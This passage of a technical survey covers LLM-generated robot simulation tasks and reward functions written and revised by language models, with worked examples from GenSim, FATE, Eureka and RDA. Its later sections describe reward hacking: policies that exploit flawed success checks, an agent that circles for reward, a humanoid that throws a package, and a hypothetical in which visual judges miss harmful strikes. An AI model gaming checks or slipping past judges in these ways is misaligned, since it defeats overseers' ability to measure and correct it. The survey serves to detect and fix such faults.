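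Their results suggest that an imperfect collection of tasks can still be useful. They trained policies on different sets of simulated tasks, fine-tuned them on a small amount of real data, and tested them on 12 tasks with a real arm. The policy trained on 70 of GPT-4's tasks succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 39.2% for one trained only on the human-written benchmark. Most of the 12 tasks involved picking objects up and placing them, which a policy can learn even from a mislabelled demonstration.

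V-CAGE, a 2026 system, targets what Li, Luo and colleagues describe as silent failures, in which the generated code runs but doesn't achieve the visual goal. Detecting these failures requires inspecting the scene. A vision-language model used for this is likely to make the same mistakes as other learned judges, such as missing a gap the camera can't show. Hua and colleagues had a related problem in GenSim2, where a vision-language model inspecting pictures of planned motions sometimes gave irrelevant answers. They attribute this to the model's poor understanding of three-dimensional robot scenes.

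### How many tasks survive the filters

The rates below come from different tasks, robots and solvers, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The last column gives the share that a person accepted.

| Tasks | Run | Solved | Accepted by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim2, single-step | 94% | 78% | Not reported |
| RoboGen, single-step, in the GenSim2 study | 94% | 58% | Not reported |
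| GenSim2, long tasks composed from a library | 100% | 68% | Not reported |
| GenSim2, long tasks planned from scratch by GPT-4 | 83% | 54% | Not reported |
| RoboGen, long tasks, in the GenSim2 study | 76% | 43% | Not reported |
| FactorSim, 12 assembly tasks | 58% | 33% | 25% |
| GenSim's step-by-step prompts, same 12 tasks | 42% | 8% | 0% |

The single-step rows show that running code is weak evidence that a task will be solved. GenSim2 and RoboGen produced running code equally often, but GenSim2's solvers completed 20 percentage points more of the tasks. Part of the difference comes from the solvers. Hua and colleagues attribute it to their motion planner, since RoboGen has a model write a reward and then relies on reinforcement learning, which fails more easily. They also found that writing the planner's settings in two stages instead of one raised the solution rate by more than 30%,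 so a task can go from unsolvable to solvable without being edited.

FactorSim's "Build Ball Pit" task is another example. The robot has to fill a container with balls, and the scripted solver often fails because the balls roll out of its field of view. Sun and colleagues judged the generated task valid, but a filter that relied on the solver's success would have discarded it.

The solver also makes the opposite error, completing tasks that don't match the prompt. It completed four of FactorSim's versions of the 12 assembly tasks, and a person rejected one of them, a bridge. The only task it completed from GenSim's step-by-step prompts was a car, which a person also rejected. Similarly, a model prompted to write a wheel-building task could specify an arrangement of blocks that looks nothing like a wheel.

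Human reviewers disagree as well. Wang, Ling and colleagues had three people with different amounts of simulation experience review 30 generated tasks, mostly by watching videos to see whether the robot's actions matched the instructions. The reviewers passed about 24, 19 and 12 tasks (80%, 63% and 41%), so the most lenient and the strictest must have disagreed on at least 12. The strictest reviewer spent the most time per task, 17 seconds on average, compared with 13 for the most lenient and 5 for the other. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a task was worthwhile, since reviewers could reject one for being uninteresting.

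RoboGen's developers found 19 failures in their 155 tasks, or only 12%. This doesn't show that RoboGen's tasks were better than GenSim's, because the RoboGen figure is a count of errors, while GenSim's reviewers gave an overall verdict. RoboGen's developers also listed verifying learned skills at scale as an open problem.

### What a solver keeps and what it throws away

Keeping only the tasks that a solver can complete predictably favors trivial tasks. In a hypothetical batch of 100 generated tasks, 60 are sound, 20 are impossible and 20 are trivially satisfied. The solver completes half of the sound tasks, none of the impossible ones and all of the trivial ones. The filter therefore keeps 30 + 20 = 50 tasks, of which 20, or 40%, are defective.

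The share of defective tasks was 40% both before and after the filter, because the solver removed 30 sound tasks along with every impossible one. The remaining defective tasks can all be completed, so an engineer who sees that a robot has completed every task in the collection has no sign that anything is wrong.

If $s$ is the number of sound tasks, $t$ the number of trivial ones and $q$ the share of sound tasks that the solver completes, the defective share of what remains is

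$$\frac{t}{t + qs}$$

If a solver completes every sound task, 20 of the 80 tasks kept are defective, or 25%. If it completes only a quarter of the sound tasks, 20 of the 35 kept are defective, or 57%. Weaker solvers therefore leave a higher share of defective tasks, because they fail on sound tasks but always complete the trivial ones. The sound tasks they exclude are also likely to be the hard ones, which are often the most useful for practice.

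Retrying helps if the solver failed by bad luck, but not if it fails a task for the same reason every time, as with the balls that roll out of view. A different solver is more useful because it may complete some of the 30 tasks that the first one missed. To remove the trivial tasks, the engineer needs a separate test, such as running the controller that doesn't move. If that test caught all 20, the 30 remaining tasks that the original solver completed would all be sound.

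If a task's code contradicts its instruction and the solver follows the code, the task counts the same as a trivial one in this calculation. Running the controller that doesn't move won't reveal the contradiction, so someone has to compare the finished scene with the instruction.

### Repairing a task instead of discarding it

Filtering discards tasks that a small change would make possible. Wei and colleagues built FATE to repair them. It uses a foundation model trained for robotics to audit tasks for a simulated arm on a wheeled base.

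Before simulation, the auditor checks whether the target is within reach, whether each object suits its purpose, whether the scene is physically plausible, and whether the objects fit the robot's body. If something is wrong, the system can move, resize or replace an object, or reword the instruction. The robot then attempts the task with a motion planner and reinforcement learning. When a step fails, the system revises the planner's settings, the reward or the scene.

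In one example, the task is to heat food in a microwave. The auditor replaces a raw egg with a prepared meal because microwaving an egg isn't sensible. The first grasp fails, so the system plans a new motion. The food then collides with the microwave, and the system resizes an object to make it fit.

Wei and colleagues report that 12.6% of the generated tasks were feasible without any audit. Checking and repairing the scene beforehand raised this to 65.4%, and adding repairs during execution raised it to 92.1%. GenSim2 scored 29.8% on the same measure. Repairs fixed 298 of the 333 failures that the auditor detected. The success rate was lowest for reinforcement learning failures, where repairs fixed 58 of 76. Some faults could be found only by attempting the task, because inspecting the scene would not have revealed them. On a task of opening a sliding window, checking the scene alone gave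 20.6%, repairs during execution alone gave 41.8%, and the two together gave about 88%.

These rates depend on FATE's own verification. In a separate test against human labels, the auditor found 81% of the faults that appear during execution.

The larger problem is in the definition of feasibility. Wei and colleagues define it as

$$\mu(\tau) = \int \mathbb{1}(\theta \in \Phi_\tau)\, d\rho(\theta)$$

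Here $\tau$ is the task, $\theta$ is a policy, $\Phi_\tau$ is the set of policies that complete the task reliably, and $\rho$ describes where the learning algorithm starts its search. $\mu$ is the probability that a policy drawn from the starting distribution already completes the task reliably. The method accepts a task when $\mu$ exceeds a minimum. An impossible task scores 0. A task that starts complete and stays complete whatever the robot does scores 1, the best possible value.

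Repairs that raise $\mu$ can make a task trivial. Wei and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a repair never shrinks the set of policies that complete the task, but a repair that makes the task easier also meets this guarantee. For example, enlarging an opening until the object drops in would meet the guarantee, even if the task was meant to practise careful insertion.

Their mathematical formulation does limit how far the repaired task may differ in meaning from the original. Their main results give figures for the feasibility and variety of the tasks, but not for that difference. Qin and colleagues make the same criticism of repair in general, that it can change a task's difficulty or meaning, and they recommend checking both that the repaired task is feasible and that it keeps the original objective. One simple check would be to show a person the original description and a video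 of the repaired task, and ask whether the robot is still practising the skill described.

### Why curricula drift towards easy tasks

Some systems build a curriculum by having a model write new tasks based on the ones the robot has completed, so the solver's bias influences later tasks and creates a feedback loop.

Suppose the 50 tasks kept in the earlier example become the model's examples for the next batch. The model again writes 20 impossible tasks in 100, and the other 80 match the examples' ratio of three sound tasks to two trivial ones, which gives 48 sound and 32 trivial tasks. The solver keeps 24 of the sound tasks and all 32 trivial ones. After another round, it keeps about 17 sound tasks and 46 trivial ones.

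| Round | Sound tasks kept | Trivial tasks kept | Trivial share | Batch completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 32 | 57% | 56% |
| 3 | 17 | 46 | 73% | 63% |

The ratio of trivial to sound tasks doubles each round because the solver passes trivial tasks twice as often. The completion rate rises from 50% to 63%, which looks like learning, but the robot in this example hasn't improved. Real generators don't copy proportions so exactly, and a robot that learns would complete more of the sound tasks, which would slow the drift toward trivial ones.

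A milder form of this occurred in GenSim. GPT-4 tended to write the kinds of tasks that were most common in GenSim's library, especially when its review of its own tasks was turned off. Many tasks involved matching colours and moving objects from one place to another, but few involved rope or piles of small objects. The developers also left out some complicated tasks, such as stacking boxes on a pallet, to improve success rates.

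One response is to select tasks of middling difficulty, for example by weighting each task by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the robot's success rate on it. Trivial tasks have $p = 1$ and impossible ones have $p = 0$, so both get a weight of zero. A goal that comes true by chance half the time gets the maximum weight, 0.25, although there is nothing to learn from it. Measuring whether $p$ rises with practice would expose that task, but it would require more training, which can take considerable computation. A full run of Eurekaverse, which trains policies on its generated terrain, takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

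OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses language models to look for tasks that are interesting and neither too easy nor too hard for the robot's current skills. To judge interest, a model compares each proposed task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it adds too little. The archive also records tasks the robot failed, which help the model judge what is currently too hard. These checks help prevent a curriculum that repeats one easy task under new names. They are less help against a trivial task that looks new, such as opening an unfamiliar window that is already open, because the description can be new even when the starting state makes the task trivial.

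In SimWorld Studio, a coding agent builds scenes in the game engine Unreal and revises them after checks on compilation, collisions, physics and appearance. The system also uses the robot's performance to adjust the scenes and the difficulty of the tasks. The physical checks catch many broken scenes, and if the generator raises the difficulty when the robot succeeds, the harder tasks counteract any drift toward trivial ones. But the difficulty adjustment still depends on a success signal. If a faulty success check passes every attempt, the generator will move on to a harder version of the task before the robot is ready.

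For this reason, Qin and colleagues recommend testing the robot on tasks specified separately from the curriculum. CurricuLLM, which has a language model write a list of subtasks and a reward for each, has been compared with other methods in this way, on a final task where a simulated humanoid had to follow a commanded velocity. The average error with CurricuLLM was 0.46 metres per second, against 0.41 with a human-designed reward and 1.13 with a single reward that a model wrote in one attempt. If the subtasks had become trivial, the velocity error would have stayed high regardless of the success rates on them.

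## Which faults reward revision repairs

A revision loop usually changes only the reward, not the task text, the simulator or the success check, so the model can repair only faults that a different reward would avoid. The model also needs evidence of the fault. Eureka supplies training statistics, while other systems return error messages, hand-picked measurements, pictures or a person's comments. Each kind of feedback exposes different faults.

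### Error messages

Code that can't run, such as RoboGen's clock reward, produces an error message, and Xie and colleagues removed nearly all such errors just by returning the messages to the model. Eureka mostly gets around them by writing 16 rewards in each round. If half of all rewards crashed, independently of one another, all 16 would crash in about one round in 65,000.

Code that runs but computes the wrong quantity produces no error message. For example, a reward may add up the readings of every simulated robot when its author meant to add up only one robot's. The result is still a valid number, so the program subtracts it from every robot's reward. GPT-4 made this mistake in a reward described below.

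### What component values add to the fitness

Fitness can show that a reward worked badly, but not which term to change. Ma and colleagues therefore had Eureka record every reward component at ten points during training, along with the fitness and average episode length. Under the feedback prompt's rules, the model must rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. If a component barely changes, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it, and if one is much larger than the rest, the model must rescale it.

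To test whether the detail in the feedback matters, Ma and colleagues reran Eureka on its nine Isaac Gym tasks with feedback that contained only the fitness values. The average score, measured relative to the human-written rewards, fell by 28.6%, and the loss was greater on robots with many joints. Two rounds of 16 rewards, with revision between them, also scored higher on both benchmarks than a single batch of 32. These results date from 2023, and a stronger model might need less help.

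The kettle task is a clear example of a fault that shows up in the values of the reward's components. Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the human-written reward as its starting point. That reward subtracts the summed distances between each hand's fingers and the handle it should hold. It also adds a pouring term, $0.5 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle, but only when both hands' sums are below 0.7. In the training log, the left hand's sum averaged about 0.88, so the pouring term was probably off much of the time, and it averaged only 0.03.

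The code also penalizes the robot for switching the pouring term on. If the right hand is in place and the spout is 0.4 from the bucket's handle, bringing the left hand's sum down from 0.85 to 0.65 reduces the distance penalties by 0.2 but adds a pouring term worth −0.3.

GPT-4 noted that the pouring term was small and success was near zero. It changed the term to $1 - 2d$, multiplied it by 5 and shrank the distance penalties. The pouring term is now +1 in the same position, and the robot learned to pass the success check. GPT-4 kept the 0.7 threshold and did not mention the negative values, so it may have fixed the fault without identifying it.

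### Why a flat component is ambiguous

The rule about unchanging components is less reliable, because a component can stay flat for reasons other than bad code. In the log for the hand that turns an object, the rotation term stayed between 0.30 and 0.36 for most of training, while consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. GPT-4 rightly kept the term. The simulator sets a new target orientation after each success, so a hand that succeeds more often also starts over more often, and its average distance from the target needn't fall.

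Another printed log follows a humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. GPT-4 first dropped a component that had been zero throughout training. Its new reward was $R_2$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. One round later it wrote $R_3$, where $a$ is the vector of motor commands:

$$R_2 = e^{v} + e^{h}, \qquad R_3 = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a\rVert/5}$$

Under $R_2$, the speed component rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while the height component stayed near 3.27. GPT-4 concluded that the height component had little effect on learning. But 3.27 corresponds to a torso height of about 1.18 metres, and the component had that value from the first checkpoint. It seems to have stayed flat because the robot kept its height throughout training and had little more reward to gain from it.

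The rescaling still reduced the imbalance between speed and height. Under $R_2$, running at 4 metres per second instead of 3 adds 34.5 to the reward, while sinking from 1.18 metres to 0.9 subtracts 0.8. Under $R_3$ the same changes add 0.40 and subtract 0.03, so speed outweighs height by a factor of 13 instead of 43. The fitness, which is the robot's speed, rose from 3.79 to 4.37. GPT-4 had changed both scales and added the effort penalty in one step, so the log doesn't show which change helped. Average episode length had levelled off at around 136 steps, which may mean that the robots kept falling, but GPT-4 didn't mention this in its reply.

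A flat reward component can also be a sign that the policy really isn't learning something. In a task where one hand throws an object to the other, the human-written reward was $e^{-10d-0.2\theta}$, where $d$ is the distance from the target position and $\theta$ the angle from the target orientation. The angle stayed near 2.2 radians throughout training, which is the average for a randomly rotated object. GPT-4's revision was intended to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but the code amounts to $e^{-12.5d-0.1\theta}$, which halves that sensitivity. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%, because the fitness function checks only whether the object comes within 0.03 of its target position.

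### Measurements chosen for the task

Unlike component values, measurements of the robot's behaviour don't depend on which reward components the model chose to write. *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a verdict of "good" or "bad" on each reward, followed by a summary of training, the success rate and a list of measurements that people had picked for the task. For a running robot, the measurements included its speed along each axis, its height and the size of its motor commands. The prompt also kept the feedback from earlier rounds, which Eureka discards.

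GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and the loop stopped when at least 95% of 100 test attempts succeeded or after five revisions. The table gives the success rates.

| Robot and task | First reward | Final reward | Human-written | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: catch a ball | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Arm: balance a ball | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Arm: push a ball into a hole | 0% | 93% | 95% | 5 |
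| Four-legged: track a velocity | 0% | 96% | 92% | 3 |
| Four-legged: run | 10% | 98% | 95% | 2 |
| Four-legged: walk to a target | 0% | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Quadcopter: hover | 0% | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Quadcopter: cross a wind field | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadcopter: track a velocity | 0% | 99% | 91% | 3 |

Six of the nine tasks went from 0% to between 85% and 100%. The training settings suited the human-written rewards, so the comparison didn't favour GPT-4. But Song, Zhou and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 with several fresh attempts and no feedback, so part of the gain may come from having more tries.

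The running task shows how a measurement can prompt a repair. The first reward put too much weight on balance, and the robot moved slowly. GPT-4 raised the weight on speed. Because the feedback included the size of the motor commands, it also added a penalty for large ones. Success rose to 90%, but the robot still moved aggressively. GPT-4 then increased the penalties for large commands and sideways drift, and success reached 98%.

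The success condition for this task covers only speed, sideways drift and height, so measuring the motor commands exposed a fault that the success rate doesn't directly measure. However, the loop uses only the success rate to decide when to stop. If the first revision had scored 96%, the loop would have ended with the aggressive movements still in place. Song, Zhou and colleagues also say that their automated feedback can't capture qualities that are hard to measure, such as a four-legged robot's gait, and that these often need a person to assess them.

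### Comparing a reward with saved attempts

CARD's ranking of saved attempts can catch a fault that the component values don't show, such as a reward that gives a failed attempt a higher total than a successful one. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to within 0.05 metres of a mark that is 0.5 metres away, and the reward at each of 50 steps is minus the remaining distance. A hard push leaves the puck at rest 0.06 metres from the mark after 5 steps, so it fails with a total of about −4.1. A gentler push brings the puck within 0.02 metres after 30 steps, so it succeeds, but its total is about −8.2.

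Comparing the two totals shows that the miss earns a higher reward. A model given this result can add a bonus of 1 for each step the puck spends within 0.05 metres of the mark, which raises the gentler push's total by about 20. The component values would have been less useful, because the distance component would have improved steadily as the policy learned to push hard, while success stayed low.

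### Pictures and step-by-step records

The argument for showing a model the motion itself is that nobody can list in advance every measurement that might matter. Ma and colleagues suggested having a vision-language model write the feedback from videos of the policy, and RDA already rates policies from still frames. A description of a video could reveal that a robot hops or drags its hip, but not its motor torque or contact force. Visual judges are often wrong even about whether a task succeeded.

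Another option is to record each step of a single attempt. Eureka's statistics are averages over many simulated robots, so they can't show that a gripper closed a centimetre to the left of a handle. Li, Luo and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system whose agents write robot programs instead of rewards. It logs every perception and control call, with images from before and after, so the agent can find the one that went wrong. On the benchmark LIBERO-PRO, this logging and a library of saved skills together raised average success from 14% to 62%. The figure doesn't separate their effects, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test for reward writing.

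### A person's written comments

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the reward reflection with comments from a person who watched the robot. The task was again to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. They kept the comments colloquial to show that the method doesn't need an expert.

GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized effort, joints at their limits and falling. The person commented that the robot moved in forward squat jumps and asked for something more like running. GPT-4 added terms that encouraged alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and discouraged having both feet off the ground. The robot then alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, in what the person called a duck walk.

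In the third round, GPT-4 set the reward to −1 for any step with the torso below 1 metre. Unlike a weighted penalty, this cancels whatever the robot earned from speed in that step. GPT-4 then added a smaller reward for height. With the new policy, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 responded by adding terms to encourage equal use of both legs and discourage fast rotation, but it left the low-torso rule out of its fourth reward. The person noticed and asked for the rule back, and GPT-4 restored it in the fifth.

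Twenty students who weren't involved in the research then compared a video of this robot with a video of the best robot from the ordinary Eureka search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. A search that selected on speed would have chosen the other robot. The comparison covered only one dialogue and one pair of videos, so it shows that comments can correct a running style, but not how reliably.

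The comments did not correct the code. The penalty for having both feet off the ground reads two entries from the list of observations. By the order in the environment's source code, those entries are forces at two joints, not contacts at the feet. The code counts how many of these readings are zero across all the simulated robots and subtracts that total from each robot's reward, so the penalty can't distinguish a robot that jumps from one that doesn't. The alternation term rewards the difference between two joint readings at a single time step, so a robot that held the joints apart without moving them would earn it too.

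A person watching the video couldn't have found these errors. A log of component values might have exposed the foot penalty, but the comments had replaced the log. Even the fourth comment, about the missing rule, concerned the code rather than the robot's motion, so someone must have read the reward to write it. The two kinds of feedback reveal different faults, and a system could supply both.

### When rewards are compared too early

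All this feedback describes the reward that won the previous round, and the wrong reward may have won. Eureka trains only one policy for each candidate and saves repeated runs for the final reward, so a lucky run can decide a round. The winner can also depend on the amount of training, which Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RHYVE* when they compared small sets of rewards at different points in training.

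At each checkpoint, the policy and its training state were copied and trained briefly under each of three rewards, and the resulting policies were scored on the same measure. On a cabinet-opening task, the early rankings were unstable or favoured a reward for partial progress. Later, a different reward consistently ranked first. A weak policy rarely reaches the situations in which the rewards differ. If two rewards differ only once the gripper holds the handle, they are identical for a robot that never touches it, and any difference in the scores is noise.

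The best reward for a beginner can therefore differ from the best one for a skilled policy. Wu, Zheng and colleagues compared training on the task's own reward from the start with warming up on the partial-progress reward first. The table gives average consecutive-success scores over eight runs.

| Training schedule | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
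| Same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up of 50, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up of 100, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training explains much of the gain in the highest score, but not the gain in the final score. Results varied widely between runs, and the warm-up helped far less when it was twice as long. With rewards written by language models, a warm-up of 50 raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates and from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Wu and colleagues don't claim that any one schedule suits every task. Every method reached the maximum on a ball-balancing task, and none learned anything useful on a cube-stacking task.

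Their final scores also point to a fault that Eureka's loop would tend to miss. Under the task reward alone, the policy lost about nine tenths of its highest score by the end of training. In Eureka's printed logs, a reward's score is the highest fitness recorded during training, so a reward whose policy peaks and then collapses would rank above one whose policy reaches a slightly lower level and stays there. The ten snapshots would show the model the decline, but it would not affect selection.

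### Faults that lower a sound fitness

A loop that selects on the fitness $F$ keeps or drops a repair according to how the repair changes $F$. Call $F$ sound if it falls whenever the robot does the intended task less well. With a sound $F$, removing any fault that matters to the task raises $F$, so the loop tends to keep the repair once the model has found it.

Many of the faults in machine-written rewards are of this kind. A robot that hovers by the bin, a chair that unfolds when it should fold and an effort penalty that keeps the arm still each produce a low success rate under a correct check. Reward terms on badly mismatched scales do too, and Eureka's statistics are well suited to exposing them. The kettle reward and most of the first attempts by Song, Zhou and colleagues are probably of this kind too, since their success rates started near zero and rose quickly.

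Revision seems to work best when the reward already uses the right quantities. On several two-handed tasks, Eureka did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one, than when it started from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

If a repair leaves $F$ unchanged, the loop may keep or discard it by chance. This applies to repairs of the reversed spin penalty and the weakened rotation term, because the fitness measured neither. If a repair lowers $F$, the loop selects against it. For example, a search that scored only speed would have favored the four-legged robot's hip-dragging gait. A person's comments can help in such cases, but only while the person, rather than the fitness, determines which reward to keep.

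If the task is impossible or its success check can never pass, Eureka's first rule has the model rewrite the entire reward after each round, even though no reward could help.

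## When reward revision raises the score and leaves the fault

When a revision loop selects rewards by a flawed score, it can choose one that produces an exploit. The rising score then looks the same as it would after a successful repair.

### Taking the maximum of a flawed score

In an invented task, 95% of the rewards a model writes train honest policies. Their true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the score measures them correctly. The other 5% train policies that never do the task, but a gap in the success check gives them a score of 0.95. The chance that a round of 16 rewards contains at least one of these exploits is

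$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

If each reward independently has a 5% chance of producing an exploit, a search of 80 rewards has a $1 - 0.95^{80} \approx 0.98$ chance of producing at least one. Policies that do the task as intended score at most 0.8 and exploits score higher, so a search that picks the highest score returns an exploit whenever it finds one.

The table gives averages for the winning reward. The last column uses the same rewards with a sound check, which scores every exploit 0.

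| Rewards tried | Chance of an exploit | Winner's score, flawed check | Winner's true success, flawed check | Winner's true success, sound check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Under the flawed check, a small search helps because the best of four rewards that aren't exploits is usually better than a single one. As the search grows further, the winning reward's true success falls towards zero while its score keeps rising, so someone who sees only the scores would choose the largest search. Under the sound check, the same search removes the exploits, since it would return one only if all 16 rewards in a round were exploits, which practically never happens.

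These figures are rough, because later rounds build on the earlier winner. Once an exploit has won, an honest reward has to score above 0.95 to displace it. If an honest reward wins, its variations may lead to exploits less than 5% of the time, so 98% could be too high. Real scores can have this flaw. In one of the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, the robot had opened the wrong drawer in most of the attempts that the learned judge scored highest.

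*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an exploit that was visible in the score. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. One machine-written reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward but succeeding about 5% of the time. When reward is high and success is low, an automatic rule adds a warning to the prompt for the next version. On this puzzle, revised rewards led to 97.6% success, compared with 58.3% for first attempts. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback, because the prompts for revised rewards also listed common mistakes to avoid.

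The rule can work only if the exploit doesn't also raise the success rate, and it sometimes gives false alarms. On another puzzle, removing the rule raised success from 71% to 100%, although with only three runs the difference may be due to chance.

### Repaired, replaced or harder to see

When the score rises, the fault may be gone, as with the agent that stopped circling. A different exploit may have replaced it, as when GPT-4 revised its running reward in response to a person's comments and the humanoid went from squat jumps to a duck walk to hopping on one foot. Or the fault may remain in a form less likely to be detected by the score, the judge or a person watching.

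A fault can survive every round of revision. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka for five rounds with the language model GPT-5 on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it gently to a target. The resulting policy delivered the package by throwing it. Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, and throwing and pushing can produce similar numbers, so the feedback gave GPT-5 little basis for revising the part of the reward that led to throwing.

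RDA, their own method, splits the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model watch several attempts by each policy. The model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. According to the summary for the package task, the humanoid kept throwing the package instead of pushing it, and later rewards addressed this. With the same language model and the same amount of training, RDA's humanoids followed their instructions better than Eureka's but succeeded about as often, so the success rates alone would not have shown that one set of policies had the fault.

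This is good evidence that pictures can reveal a fault that numbers don't, but weaker evidence that RDA's policies were free of faults. GPT-5 selected the policies using videos, and GPT-4.1 also used videos to grade how well they followed the instructions. The two models are related, so they may miss the same faults, and neither can judge from video how hard the humanoid pushes.

Selecting on a visual judge could even favour faults that are hard to see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives its judge 20 evenly spaced frames from each of three attempts, which on the patient-care tasks is about one frame every 50 steps. Suppose that in each attempt one policy presses hard on the patient's arm for 25 steps, and another strikes it for 5. The chance that at least one frame shows the contact is about 88% for the press and only 27% for the strike. If the judge lowers its rating when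 it sees the contact, the search will tend to keep the policy that strikes. Stopping the same moving robot arm in a fifth of the time takes five times the average force, so the strike could do more harm. This example is hypothetical, and no published search seems to have tracked a fault closely enough to show whether it happens.

There is some evidence that visual judges become less useful as policies improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared completion ratings from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On high-scoring policies, the ratings differed from the scores by about 0.42 on average, nearly double the gap on weaker policies, while the gap for human raters stayed near 0.23 for both groups. The judge is therefore least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, which is the comparison that later rounds of a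 search have to make.

RDA also changes its own criteria. After each round, the vision-language model rewrites any subtask it finds ambiguous, and the next round's policies are scored on the new list. This can correct a bad list, but a score that rises between rounds may then reflect easier subtasks instead of better behaviour, and RDA returns the highest-scoring reward from all rounds. Rescoring the best policies from earlier rounds on the final list would make the scores comparable.

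### Six methods with equal training budgets

If repeated revision reliably removed faults, we might expect methods with better feedback to outperform the others, and later rounds to keep adding large gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides a fairly clean test of both expectations. It compares six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. On each benchmark, all methods used the same learning algorithm and settings. Each search ran five rounds of eight rewards and so trained 40 policies, half of Eureka's original 80, except CARD, which trains one policy per round and used about a tenth as much training.

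The methods' results were surprisingly similar. REvolve did best on three of the four benchmarks, and no other method was consistently ahead of the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than a tenfold difference in training would suggest.

The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly raised the benchmark score:

- testing the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest
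- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness
- showing the model the last four turns of the search

With 95% confidence intervals, about one in 30 useless choices would look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be luck. Part of the gain from using task success is also built in, because the search then selects on something close to the measure later used to grade it.

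Feedback on individual reward components had no clear benefit in these tests, although Ma and colleagues had found that it raised Eureka's scores. Both results may be right, since they come from different tasks and from language models about three years apart. A stronger model may write a sensible first reward more often and gain less from the component values.

Extra rounds also brought diminishing gains in score. The researchers attribute this to the rewards being mostly weighted sums, so that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. New weights can repair a penalty that is ten times too large, but they can't make up for a missing condition, such as a requirement that the robot lift the object before placing it. Selection alone would also produce diminishing returns. In the invented task, the best honest reward improves from 0.75 to 0.79 when the sound search grows from 16 rewards to 80.

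Another experiment in the same work suggests that much of the improvement that seems to come from revision comes from selection. The researchers had Eureka write 80 rewards for each of ten robot-arm tasks and varied how many it wrote per round. A single round of 80 rewards, with no feedback, scored about 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16, a difference too small to be meaningful. Revision mattered more when Eureka wrote fewer rewards. With 16 rewards in total, a single round did worst on three tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), while the other seven showed no clear difference.

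A single round of independent rewards includes no step for diagnosing faults. It can avoid a fault only if some reward happens to lack it and that reward scores highest. If a loop with feedback does little better, the quality of the score probably matters more than the model's reasoning about what went wrong. Many of these tasks were easy, though, and the result might not hold on tasks where nearly every first attempt fails.

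The researchers also used the benchmark score to choose the search procedure itself. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped at one, named ERA-U, that beat RDA by 0.21 in task success. ERA-U never uses the benchmark score during a search. ERA-S, a variant that selects on the reference reward, ranked first over all 21 tasks, and ERA-U ranked second. The ranking held when the researchers left out every task used in development, so the gain isn't confined to those tasks. But the scores for the other tasks were also imperfect, and human raters found that none of the methods, including the two new ones, consistently combined success with natural behaviour on the humanoid and patient-care tasks.

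### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Scores show whether the policies improved. Comparing the rewards directly could show whether the objective also improved, but two rewards can look very different and still train the same behaviour. For example, neither doubling every number in a reward nor adding potential-based shaping changes which policy is best.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance that ignores such differences. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step rewrites each reward in a standard form:

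$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action and $s'$ is the next state. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. If $R$ contains a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the averaged terms contain the same quantities with opposite signs and cancel it.

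The second step takes a sample of transitions and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance ranges from 0, for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, to 1, for exact opposites. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71. For the cube and the bin, adding a potential-based hint to the final bonus would leave the distance at 0, but adding a reward of 0.8 for every step spent hovering would not.

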